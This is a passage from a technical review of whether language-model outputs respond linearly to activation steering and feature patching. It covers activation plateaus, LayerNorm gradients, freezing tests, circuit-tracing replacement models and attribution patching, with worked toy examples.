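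Braun's main evidence that nonlinear representations cause poor steering is that steering works better when the activation differences for individual training pairs point the same way as their average, and when the two classes separate well along that direction. This is good evidence about whether one direction suits all the examples, but weak evidence about the shape of the response along it. The response could be a straight line on every prompt and still be steeper on some than on others. The thesis also suggests that prompts may need different steering strengths, which a separate dose-response curve for each prompt would test.

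Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the work on slopes to six models and 38 datasets in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They computed a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes, and found that it had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. Part of this correlation may come from how the dose is measured. If a strength of 1 means adding the whole mean difference, a longer vector gives both a higher ratio and bigger steps, so the slope would be steeper even in a linear model. Measuring the dose by the change in projection would remove this effect.

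Averages can also hide mixed results on reasoning tasks. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), stronger steering often changed more answers, but it improved some and made others worse. Each setting had only 16 problems, too few to estimate a curve, but counting improved and worsened answers separately shows that both effects occurred.

### Responses that rise and then fall

Steering that works at low strengths can fail at high ones. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits and personas such as pirates and public figures. They added mean-difference vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. The score for the target trait rose to a peak at low to moderate coefficients, then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached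 zero at large coefficients.

A single slope would misrepresent these results. For most personas, small coefficients produced the trait, but the slope of the trait score against the coefficient was negative. Some formatting behaviours kept improving with stronger steering.

Bas and Novak also found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked (r = −0.045). This doesn't necessarily conflict with Bhattarai and Alhanai's correlation of 0.76, because the two papers measured different things. Bas and Novak used judges' scores for generated text, which fall once the text becomes incoherent, while Bhattarai and Alhanai used the slope of a logit difference. Their predictor, the signal-to-noise ratio, also accounts for the spread within each class.

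The coefficient at which the effect peaks depends partly on the vector's length. For a vegan persona, vectors made from more examples worked best at higher coefficients. Bas and Novak attribute this to more stable vectors, but they also report that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the dataset grew. If the vector shrank too, the same coefficient moved the activation less, and the peak would have shifted even if the vectors were no better.

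A token's probability can follow an inverted U even when every logit is exactly linear in the dose, so this shape alone does not rule out linearity. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves this in a simplified model with no normalization or MLP layers. As the dose increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls because other tokens' logits grow faster, and only the tokens with the fastest-growing logits keep becoming more likely.

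Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens whose logits at dose t are 4, 2t and 4t − 8:

| Dose | Logits | Probability of the middle token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 0, −8 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4, 6, 4 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 8 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 4, 12, 16 | 0.02 |

The middle token's logit rises by 2 with each dose step, and so does its lead over the first token. Yet its probability rises and then falls, forming a nearly perfect hump. In the same paper, eleven real language models showed similar humps.

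In the paper, how often a whole concept appeared in generated text mostly followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength increased. The exceptions came from ranges of strength where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* also reports S-shaped curves for how often a model's answers match a persona, which is consistent with log-odds that rise linearly. With long contexts, though, the behaviour was near its ceiling at every strength, where an S-curve is too flat to distinguish linear log-odds from curved ones. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), steering that kept the text fluent had little effect on tokens that the context hardly supported, which is consistent with the flat lower end of the curve.

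The model's loss on ordinary text is curved for a different reason. The steering-strength paper proves that, in its simplified model, the loss grows with the square of the strength near zero, so doubling a small dose quadruples the increase in loss. Tests on a million tokens of web text showed the same U-shaped curve. This pattern favours small doses, because the intended effect on a logit difference grows only in proportion to the dose. The curvature also makes the loss as unsuitable for a linearity test as probabilities are.

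### Activation plateaus

In some experiments, the output barely changes until the dose reaches a threshold. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions without changing their length. The output hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they used random vectors in place of real activations, the output had no such plateau.

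They measured the change in output with the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Like the loss, it starts flat even in a linear model, so a flat start alone is weak evidence of nonlinearity. The contrast between real and random activations is better evidence. They also found that rotating an activation towards another real one changed the output sooner than rotating it in a random direction, but Heimersheim later wrote that a flaw in the baseline might explain much of that difference.

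Later in 2024, *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* found plateaus in larger models, including OLMo-7B. Moving from one prompt's activation to another's usually crossed a single sharp boundary between two stable regions. Untrained models had no such regions, so the plateaus come from training rather than from the architecture. The boundaries became sharper with more training and in larger models.

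Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, used a measure that suits a linearity test better. They took two prompts that differed only in the last token, moved that token's activation gradually from one to the other in GPT-2 Large, and computed

distance from A / (distance from A + distance from B)

where A and B are the outputs on the two prompts. If the model were linear and the activation moved in a straight line, this ratio would equal the fraction of the way travelled. They moved it along an arc instead, so even a linear model would deviate slightly. For some pairs the ratio was in fact fairly straight. For others it stayed near 0, jumped, and then stayed near 1.

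The plateaus became flatter as more layers separated the patch from the measurement. The weekday staircase that Gupta and colleagues found changed with depth in the same way. When Shinkle and Heimersheim held the MLP outputs constant, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the attention outputs constant made little difference, and a version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus. Most of these results come from a few example pairs in one model.

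These experiments moved whole activations or used random directions, while a feature patch moves the activation along one chosen direction. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested single directions, including gender, in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated activations at layer 2 and recorded the angle at which the change near the output passed a threshold. They did this for pairs of mean-difference directions, such as wealth and gender, and for mixtures of the two.

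If the model's response did not depend on how we chose the two directions, the angles for the mixtures would trace an ellipse, whose equation has an exponent of 2. The measured exponent was about 2.3, compared with about 2 for random directions, so mixtures needed larger angles than pure directions before the output changed. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction, in which the model suppresses small disturbances but lets real features through. The effect is consistent but small. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture needs an angle only about 5% larger than a pure direction does.

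Either a plateau around the male names' activations or a smooth upward curve could explain why the first dose in GPT-Neo added 2.40 logits and the second 5.43. Testing more doses would distinguish them. If there were a plateau, doses of 0.25 and 0.5 would barely change the output, which would jump at a later dose and then level off. If the curve were a parabola, each equal increase in dose would add more logits than the one before, by a constant amount. The tester would have to look at each pair separately, because if every pair jumped sharply but at a different dose, spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average would be a straight line.

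## Finding which layers break linearity

A nonzero second difference or interaction shows that the response is nonlinear, but not which layers are responsible. In the gender experiment, 18 layers lie between the patch and the logits. To narrow down the source, we can *freeze* normalization, attention or the MLPs, one at a time. We hold the frozen part at its values from the unpatched base run, repeat the patch, and measure how much the second difference and the interaction shrink.

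### How to run a freezing test

1. Run the model on the base prompt. Save the denominator of every normalization layer, every attention weight, and the input, output and slope of every MLP unit. (A unit is one entry of the vector to which the MLP applies its nonlinear function. Its slope is the rate at which its output changes with its input.)
2. Run the patches at doses 0, 1 and 2 for the second difference, and the forward and reverse patches for the interaction.
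3. Repeat these runs with the saved denominators in place of the ones the model would compute. Then do the same with the saved attention weights alone, and with the saved MLP slopes alone.
4. Compare the second difference and the interaction with their original values.

A frozen normalization layer still subtracts the mean, which is a linear operation, but it divides by the saved denominator. A frozen attention head uses its saved attention weights to combine information from the current activations. A frozen MLP unit replaces its nonlinear function φ with the tangent line at its saved input z₀, so its output for a new input z is φ(z₀) + φ′(z₀)(z − z₀).

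With all three frozen, each layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results and adds constants. Any chain or sum of such steps has the same form, so the observable is exactly linear in the activation. The second difference and the interaction must therefore be zero, which is a good check on the code. As another check, every frozen run at dose 0 must reproduce the base output.

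Measuring the interaction also requires runs on the counterfactual prompt that use values saved from the base prompt, so the two prompts must line up token by token. These values may suit the counterfactual prompt badly, so the test is worth repeating with values saved from the counterfactual run.

Freezing an MLP's slopes keeps the linear part of its response to the change. In their work on activation plateaus, Shinkle and Heimersheim instead held the MLP's output constant, which removes the whole response, including any linear part. A freezing test can also check, for a particular feature, Hewitt's view in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that attention matters less than MLPs and normalization.

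### The gradient of LayerNorm

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the entries of the activation x, giving z = Px, where P is the matrix that performs the subtraction. Apart from a constant factor, learned weights and a learned bias, its output is z/‖z‖, where ‖z‖ is the length of z. If the rest of the model uses the dot product of this output with a direction n, the quantity of interest is n·z/‖z‖.

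If we shift z by a small vector δ, two things change. The numerator changes by δ, and the length changes by u·δ, where u = z/‖z‖ is the direction of z. Together they change the quotient by (δ − (u·δ)u)/‖z‖. The gradient with respect to x is therefore

∇ = (1/‖Px‖) P (I − uuᵀ) n

The factor (I − uuᵀ) removes the part of n along u, because moving z along u changes only its length, and the division cancels that change. P removes the part of n along the vector of all ones, because subtracting the mean cancels any number added to every entry. So LayerNorm removes only two of the *d* dimensions from n, then divides the result by the length of its input.

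Dunefsky and Cohan prove that this hardly turns a random direction. If the entries of n are independent draws from a normal distribution and *d* is at least 8, the expected angle between n and the gradient is less than

2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1))

For GPT-Neo's 2,048 dimensions, this bound is 0.0442 radians, or about 2.5 degrees. The paper's appendix gives the same figure but states the dimension as 512, for which the formula gives 0.0885 radians. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so its bound is about half as large.

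Dunefsky and Cohan computed three directions with and without the LayerNorm gradients, and the angles between the two versions were also small. They were 3.8 degrees for pronouns (cosine similarity 0.9978), 2.6 degrees for political party (0.9990) and 2.1 degrees for C against Python (0.9994). Dunefsky and Cohan suggest that the pronoun angle is the largest because its path goes through several LayerNorms.

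The theorem assumes that n has no particular relation to the activation. If n points mostly along the activation, normalization can rotate it by a large angle. In the two-dimensional example at the beginning, the activation is (8, 3) and the feature direction is (1, 0), and the gradient is 69 degrees away from the feature direction. A very large steering vector can create the same problem in a real model, because adding it turns the activation towards the steering vector's direction.

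LayerNorm can change a feature vector's length a lot even when it barely changes the vector's direction. Its gradient is inversely proportional to ‖Px‖, so the same shift has half the effect when ‖Px‖ is twice as large. Dunefsky and Cohan found that input lengths vary widely between layers of GPT-Neo, so ignoring LayerNorm can give the right direction but the wrong length.

The patch also changes the length of the activation, which causes curvature. Suppose the patch direction is perpendicular to z and the next layer reads the normalized vector along that direction. If the shift d at dose 1 is a fifth of the length of z, the second unit of dose adds 11% less than the first. If d equals the length of z, the second unit adds 74% less. Comparing d with the length of z therefore quickly shows whether normalization at the patched token could matter.

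### Small rotations and large errors

A direction that hardly turns doesn't show that we can safely treat normalization as linear. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found large errors from doing so in GPT-2 Small. To calculate each attention head's exact direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and recomputed the final LayerNorm. They also made a linear estimate by keeping the LayerNorm's saved denominator instead of recomputing it. Over 1,000 sequences, the linear estimate was off by an average of 49% of the size of the exact effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%.

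Baroni and colleagues then removed LayerNorm from the model altogether by replacing the denominators with constants one layer at a time and fine-tuning the model in between. Its final loss on web text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms. The error of the linear estimate was 58% in the control and 0% in the model without LayerNorm. The 0% is guaranteed because nothing nonlinear remained between the heads' outputs and the logits.

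The 49% error and the cosines of 0.998 are compatible because a small rotation can change a dot product by a large percentage. Suppose a head's output is at 88 degrees to n, so the cosine between them is 0.035. Turning n by 3.8 degrees towards the head's output raises the cosine to 0.101, which nearly triples the head's effect. Turning n the same amount the other way lowers the cosine to −0.031, which changes the effect's sign. Most pairs of vectors in spaces with thousands of dimensions are this close to perpendicular.

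A linear estimate of a head's effect can be wrong because it holds the denominator fixed, while removing the head changes it. Suppose the rest of the residual stream contributes 100 to the correct token's logit before the division, the head contributes 2, and the denominator is 10. The logit is 10.2, and the linear estimate of the head's effect is 2/10 = 0.2. If removing the head lowers the denominator to 9.9, the logit becomes 100/9.9, or about 10.1. The exact effect is therefore about 0.1, half the linear estimate, even though the denominator changed by only 1%.

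*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measured this compensation on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The change in the final denominator offset about 30% of the effect on average across many layers. This average counts negative values as 0 and values above 100% as 100%.

A logit difference is usually much less sensitive to the denominator, because the division rescales both logits by the same factor. In the example, suppose the head still contributes 2 to the difference between two logits, but the rest of the stream contributes only 4. The linear estimate is again 0.2, and the exact effect is 6/10 − 4/9.9 = 0.196, an error of 2%. Baroni and colleagues' 49% is for single logits, so it probably overstates the error for observables such as " she" minus " he".

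By the same reasoning, the final LayerNorm is an unlikely cause of the curvature in GPT-Neo. A straight line through the first two mean bias scores reaches 1.85 at dose 2, but the actual mean was 4.88. If we treat the means as coming from one prompt, LayerNorm could explain the gap only if its denominator shrank by about 60% at dose 2. Normalization at the patched token tends to flatten the response at large doses, but this response steepened. Attention and MLP layers are better candidates, although Dunefsky and Cohan didn't run the test that would confirm this.

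Baroni and colleagues also checked attribution patching, which estimates a patch's effect from a gradient. They patched the residual stream before each block on 480 prompts of the indirect object task. Removing LayerNorm didn't make the estimates more accurate, although earlier work had led them to expect it would. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. They reasonably conclude that other nonlinearities are probably responsible for the errors, but fine-tuning the model to work without LayerNorm may have made it more nonlinear elsewhere. Freezing the LayerNorm denominators in the original model would avoid this problem.

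*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) includes a freezing test of this kind, using deletions instead of feature patches. In a 340-million-parameter model, setting four coordinates with unusually large values to zero before the attention layers cut the mean score on four tasks from 28.9% to 4.5%. With the normalization denominators held at their values before the deletion, the score fell only to 15.2%, so the change in denominators accounted for a little under half of the damage. In a larger model, freezing the denominators lowered the score after the deletion from 28.9% to 22.3%. The change in denominators can therefore increase the damage in one model and reduce it in another.

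Freezing normalization can remove a feature's whole effect, not only its curvature. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP that raise or lower all logits by about the same amount, which by itself doesn't change the probabilities. They change the model's confidence through the denominator of the final LayerNorm. When Baroni and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with their averages, the original model's loss changed, but the loss of the model without LayerNorm did not. The results of a freezing test should therefore include the effect at dose 1 as well as the second difference.

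### Attention: where a head looks and what it copies

A patch at the name token can change both how much a later head attends to the name and what the head copies from it. Suppose a head at the last position attends only to the name and a comma. The softmax gives the name a weight of

e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the head's scores for the name and the comma. Both scores are 0 in the base run, and each unit of dose raises z₁ by 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). Each unit also raises the value that the head copies from the name by 4, measured by its effect on the observable. The comma contributes nothing.

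| Dose | Attention to the name | Value copied from the name | Output | Output with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −2 | −1.0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 6 | 5.4 | 3 |

The first unit of dose adds 2.5 and the second adds 3.9, so the second difference is 1.4. The curve bends upwards, as in the gender experiment, although the copied value rises linearly. With attention frozen, each unit adds 2 and the second difference is zero.

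Freezing the attention weights removes part of the slope along with the curvature, so the frozen line isn't tangent to the curve. The curve's slope at dose 0 is 1.45, because attending more to a name with a negative value lowers the output at first, and the frozen line leaves out this effect. Freezing an MLP unit as described above removes only the curvature, since the straight line has the unit's true slope. The fully frozen model is therefore linear, but its slope usually differs from the original model's gradient.

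*Chaos in reason* (2026) splits a head's response in the same way, into a value term with fixed attention and a routing term for the change in attention. The value term can't amplify a disturbance by more than the head's own weight matrices do, because the attention weights only average the copied values. The routing term is nonlinear, and it stayed active throughout the model that the paper examined because attention was fairly spread out, with entropy between 40% and 80% of the maximum across heads and layers. The routing term would be small if each head put nearly all its attention on one token, because the softmax is almost flat there.

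Whether attention responds to a steering vector also depends on where we add it. Adding the same number to all of a head's scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so steering a head's queries redirects its attention only if the scores shift unevenly across tokens (*Don't Lose Focus*, 2026). In the same paper, stronger steering took attention away from important tokens more often. Patching only the name token almost always shifts the scores unevenly, because in the next attention layer it changes later tokens' scores for the name and no other token.

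If we add the same vector s to every token's values, a head's output changes by the same amount whatever its attention weights are, because the weights sum to 1. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) derives this result for a head without the normalization before it. If we add s only to the name's values, the change is multiplied by the head's attention to the name, and any change in that attention makes the response nonlinear. The response to a vector may therefore appear linear when we add it at every position but not when we add it at one.

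### MLPs: a unit crosses its threshold

The simplest MLP unit, a ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. Suppose a patch makes a unit's input −1, 0 and 1 at doses 0, 1 and 2. Its outputs are then 0, 0 and 1, so the second difference is 1. With only doses 0 and 1, the unit would seem not to respond to the feature.

Freezing this unit keeps its base slope of zero, so it outputs 0 at every dose, even where the unfrozen unit responds. If many units were off in the base run and switched on during the patch, the frozen model would greatly underestimate the feature's effect at large doses.

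Many recent models, including Llama 3, use *gated* MLPs. Each unit computes two linear functions of its input, g and u, and outputs φ(g) × u. To freeze such a unit, we use the straight-line approximation for changes in both:

change in output ≈ φ′(g) u Δg + φ(g) Δu

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives this formula for steering and notes that the terms the formula omits grow with the square of the shift. One of these terms comes from the product of Δg and Δu. Suppose φ(g) = g, which is nearly true of common activation functions when g is large, and that g and u both go from 10 to 20. The unit's output rises from 100 to 400, but the formula predicts only 300. Gated MLPs can therefore cause curvature even when no unit crosses a threshold.

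### Why the order of freezing matters

You can't always split the second difference into separate contributions from attention, MLPs and normalization. Suppose the head in the table copies the output of the ReLU unit. The attention weights are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and the copied values are 0, 0 and 1. Multiplying them gives outputs of 0, 0 and 0.9, so the second difference is 0.9.

| Order | Removed by freezing attention | Removed by freezing the MLP |
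|---|---|---|
| Attention first | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| MLP first | 0 | 0.9 |

If we freeze attention first, the output becomes 0, 0 and 0.5, and we attribute the remaining 0.5 to the MLP. If we freeze the MLP first, the head has nothing to copy, so freezing attention afterwards changes nothing. The other 0.4, whose attribution depends on the order, arises only when the unit switches on *and* attention to it rises, so we can't attribute it to the MLP or attention alone.

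Freezing can also make the second difference larger. An MLP may steepen a response while a normalization layer flattens it, so the two nearly cancel. Freezing the normalization would then leave the MLP's curvature uncancelled, and the output would curve more than it does in the complete model.

Three kinds of computation give only eight combinations of frozen and unfrozen, so running them all is practical. For each kind, we can report how much the second difference falls when we freeze it first and how much it falls when we freeze it after the other two. If these numbers are far apart, the effect of freezing that kind depends on the order, and a single percentage such as "MLPs cause 60% of the curvature" would be misleading.

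### Narrowing it down to single layers

Once we know which kind of component matters most, we can freeze it in one layer and then add layers one at a time. For example, if the MLPs matter most in GPT-Neo, we could freeze them in layer 6 only, then in layers 6 and 7, and continue to layer 23. A large drop in the second difference after adding a layer suggests that this layer helps break linearity. We can repeat the process from layer 23 backwards to check whether the result depends on the order.

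An MLP's nonlinearity can matter much more in some layers than in others. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) replaced MLPs in GPT-2 Medium with fixed linear maps, starting from the middle of the model and fine-tuning for 50 steps after each replacement. After two replacements, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9.3% lower than the original model's. After five, covering layers 10 to 14, the model predicted text as well as the original. Each further replacement raised perplexity by about 5 percentage points, so nonlinearity seemed to matter more in layers further from the middle.

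This result gives some support for treating some MLPs as linear, but it is weaker evidence than a freezing test. Fine-tuning lets the other layers compensate for the missing nonlinearity, and it could also explain some of the improvement. Perplexity averages over all kinds of text, so an MLP that hardly affects perplexity could still cause most of the curvature for one feature.

A freezing test must also use the same doses as the original experiment, because much smaller doses can hide the curvature. *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity* (2026) added random vectors of different sizes to activations in LLaMA-2-7B. At a relative size of 0.0001, the model responded almost linearly, and each layer acted on the change like a fixed matrix. Larger changes did not get this linear response, because normalization, softmax and saturating MLP units reshaped them.

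### Linear models of a single prompt

Some researchers freeze nonlinear computations to explain how a model produces a particular output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, froze the normalization denominators, attention weights and MLP gates of several open models with up to 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, this produced a set of matrices that reproduced the model's final vector from the input embeddings with a relative error of about one in a million.

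This accuracy is not evidence that the models respond linearly. For example, if we write x³ as x² × x and freeze x² at its value for x = 3, we get the linear function 9x. This gives the right answer at x = 3, which is 27, but at x = 4 it gives 36 instead of 64. Its slope is also wrong at x = 3, where it is 9 instead of 27. Golden freezes the value of each MLP gate in much the same way, instead of using the unit's true slope, and points out that the match holds at the original input but not near it, which is why a linearity test has to change the input.

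Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a frozen model for each prompt and did test it with changes. They replaced the MLPs with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features, each of which reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Running an 18-layer language model with this replacement gave the same most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. For each prompt they studied, they therefore made three more changes:

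- They added the difference between the MLPs' real outputs and the transcoder's outputs as a constant.
- They fixed the attention weights at their values on that prompt.
- They fixed the normalization denominators in the same way.

The resulting *local replacement model* matches the original model exactly on that prompt. The input to each feature is a sum of linear contributions from earlier features, the token embeddings and the error constants. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as a graph. The whole model is still nonlinear, because each feature activates only when its input passes a threshold. The graph shows the strength of each connection, but not what would happen if a patch activated a new feature.

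To test whether the replacement model also predicted the effects of interventions, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the activation at one token in both models and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the squared error was about 40% of the size of the real change. The errors grew from layer to layer. The predicted direction of the change gradually became less accurate, while its predicted size could be very wrong. They suspect the cause is the missing normalization, since the normalization denominators in a real model would limit a growing disturbance. This would fit the LayerNorm gradient, which changes the length of a direction much more than its angle.

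The graphs did better at predicting which features matter. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. That is high enough to suggest which connections to investigate, but a linearity test needs the sizes of the effects, and a rank correlation doesn't show whether the predicted sizes are right.

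These results don't measure the error from linearization alone. Some of the error comes from the transcoder, which may respond to a disturbance differently from the MLPs it replaced. Ameisen and colleagues also froze the attention weights in the original model during the comparison, so attention couldn't change in either model. The true error is probably larger wherever a disturbance would change the attention weights.

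Frozen attention can also hide the most important step in a computation. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks option B as correct, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. They write that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless". A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread extends the method to break down attention computations too.

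Three papers from 2026 also use the frozen approach. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* fixes attention weights and normalization denominators, and *DifFRACT* adapts the method to diffusion models. *ADAG* traces circuits through the MLPs' own neurons instead of transcoder features, which avoids the transcoder's errors. All three replacement models leave the output on the original prompt unchanged, but as with Golden's matrices, this doesn't show how well they predict the result of a patch. To find out, we would apply the same feature patch to the frozen and original models at several doses, letting attention change in the original, and plot the two outputs against each other.

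## Predicting the patch from gradients and correcting the error

The simplest linear model of a prompt uses the gradient of the observable with respect to the activation. Unlike a frozen model, it always has the right slope at the base prompt. *Attribution patching* uses this gradient to forecast what a patch will do without running it. If g is the gradient in the base run, the forecast for replacing the whole activation is g·(x_cf − x_base). A feature patch changes the activation by only d y, so its forecast is

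predicted change = (g·y) d

Here g·y is the slope of the output along the feature direction, and d is the change in the projection. In the earlier example, y was (0.6, 0.8) and d was 2.6. If the gradient is (2, −1), the slope is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the forecast is 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.04 logits.

One backward pass, the calculation that gives gradients during training, produces g for every layer and token position. That pass and the ordinary runs on the two prompts are enough to predict the effects of patches along any number of directions. The predicted effect of patching a whole activation is the sum of the predicted effects of patching its perpendicular components.

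In a linearity test, the error in attribution patching's prediction is evidence of nonlinearity, because a linear model would have no such error. Most people use attribution patching to save computation, and they treat the error as a nuisance.

### The forecast error and the gap

The forecast error is the patched output minus the forecast, while the gap is the counterfactual output minus the patched output. Either can be zero when the other is not, as three of the earlier toy models show:

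| Model | Forecast | Patched output | Counterfactual output | Forecast error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 2s + 3r | −1 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Y = s³ | 5 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| Y = s + 2sr | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The gradient-based prediction is exact for Y = 2s + 3r because the model is linear. For Y = s³, the slope at s = −1 is 3, so the predicted rise from patching s to 1 is 6, but the actual rise is 2.

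If the forecast error on any prompt is larger than rounding error, the output isn't linear in the activation. Zero error doesn't prove that the output is linear, since the nonlinear model Y = s + 2sr also has no forecast error.

Suppose the output at dose t is a + bt + ct². The forecast from the gradient at dose 0 is a change of b at dose 1, but the real change is b + c, so the forecast error is c, half the second difference. Dunefsky and Cohan report no gradient forecast for their gender patch, but a parabola through their three mean bias scores has b = 0.9 and c = 1.5. If the response had that shape, the gradient forecast would have been a rise of 0.9 logits, while the patch produced a rise of 2.4.

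Another test that takes little compute is to run a backward pass on the counterfactual prompt and compare the gradients from the two runs, which are equal if the model is linear. This test detects the nonlinearity in Y = s + 2sr, whose slope along s depends on r. But equal slopes don't establish linearity, since Y = s³ has a slope of 3 at both s = −1 and s = 1.

### Large patches and normalization

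The method comes from Neel Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023), which estimates that using gradients to test every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL is about 30,000 times faster than running each patch separately. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the gradient predicted the effects of patching individual heads and most layers' outputs well. It predicted poorly for the first MLP layer and for patches that replaced the whole residual stream at a position. Nanda had expected the predictions for residual-stream patches near the last layer to be almost perfect, and attributes their failure to LayerNorm.

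For example, suppose the model divides the activation by its length and outputs the first entry. Patching the activation from (1, 0) to (0, 1) lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the gradient at (1, 0) is zero, because normalization cancels any change in length and a tiny sideways move hardly affects the first entry, so the predicted change is zero.

Nanda suggests treating the normalization denominators as constants, which gives the correct forecast of −1 here. This works because both activations have the same length. If the patch changed the length, holding the denominators constant would create a new error. Normalization is unlikely to be the only problem, since removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 didn't improve Baroni and colleagues' forecasts.

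A feature patch is usually a much smaller change, along a direction nearly perpendicular to the activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence that this makes the gradient's forecast more accurate. For whole residual-stream patches in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, the median forecast error was 42–45% of the real effect, compared with 4–5% for attention heads. Zhang and Wang also patched single directions from sparse autoencoders, about 2,500 in each of two layers of GPT-2 small, and the correlation between forecast and real effects was above 0.999. This is encouraging for feature patches, but the mean forecast error was below 0.001, so most of these directions probably had very small effects. The gradient may not do as well for a gender direction that moves the output by several logits.

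### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for important components that attribution patching misses in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and found two common causes of these misses.

Gradients can mispredict a patch's effect when attention starts out saturated. If only one token's score changes, its attention weight is an S-shaped function of that score. Suppose the score, relative to the other tokens, goes from −6 to 2. The weight rises from 0.002 to 0.88, but the slope at −6 is only 0.0025, so extrapolating from the gradient gives a rise of 0.02. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it. Doing this for all the queries and keys in a prompt (the vectors from which heads calculate their scores) takes less computation than two forward passes.

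The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the forecast total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the real total. To find such components, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the forecasts. When they block the layer that carries the −9, only the direct effect of 10 remains. They call the method with both changes AtP\*.

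Neither change carries over directly to a feature patch. The softmax correction applies to a patch on one head's query or key, but a shift in the residual stream changes the queries, keys and values of many heads at once. Averaging absolute values discards the sign of the effect, and the average no longer predicts the result of any particular patch. This was acceptable for Kramár and colleagues because they wanted to rank very many components and then check the top ones exactly. They present no evidence on how accurate the predicted sizes are, and suggest ordinary patching for coarse components such as whole layers.

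These failures can still affect a feature patch. A predicted effect near zero might mean that the feature doesn't matter, but it could also come from a saturated attention head or from effects that nearly cancel.

### Why one Jacobian needed scaling up

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that gradients can underestimate effects consistently. They asked whether GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalls facts through a linear function. In a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the", let s be a middle-layer activation at the last token of the name, and let o be the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The *Jacobian* is the matrix of slopes of every entry of o with respect to every entry of s. Hernandez and colleagues averaged it over eight examples to get a matrix W, and approximated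 o as

o ≈ βWs + b

where b is a constant vector and β is a multiplier. If the gradient had the right size, β would be 1. With β = 1, the approximation gave the same top token as the model for 43% of subjects, averaged over relations. With β = 2.25, this rose to 59%.

To check whether the Jacobian was too small, they used it to predict the change in o between two subjects and compared the prediction with the actual change. The actual change was 2.5 times the predicted change for the sports that athletes play, 3.1 times for categories of objects, 4.2 times for capital cities and 4.3 times for the birthplaces that names suggest. The slopes along the line from one subject to the other must add up to the actual change, so the response has to be steeper between subjects than it typically is at the subjects themselves.

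Hernandez and colleagues attribute the problem to layer normalization, which doesn't pass on changes in scale, and this can explain part of it. If two activations have the same length and an angle θ between them, the gradient of a single normalization underestimates the change by a factor of 1/cos²(θ/2). This factor is 1.3 at 60 degrees, 2 at 90 degrees, and 4 only at 120 degrees. Other layers probably contribute too, for instance through activation plateaus.

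*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) describes the role of β differently. It says that without scaling, the part of the approximation that is the same for every subject dominates, so the approximation returns much the same answer for every subject. The two accounts are compatible, because a slope that is too small makes the subjects look too similar.

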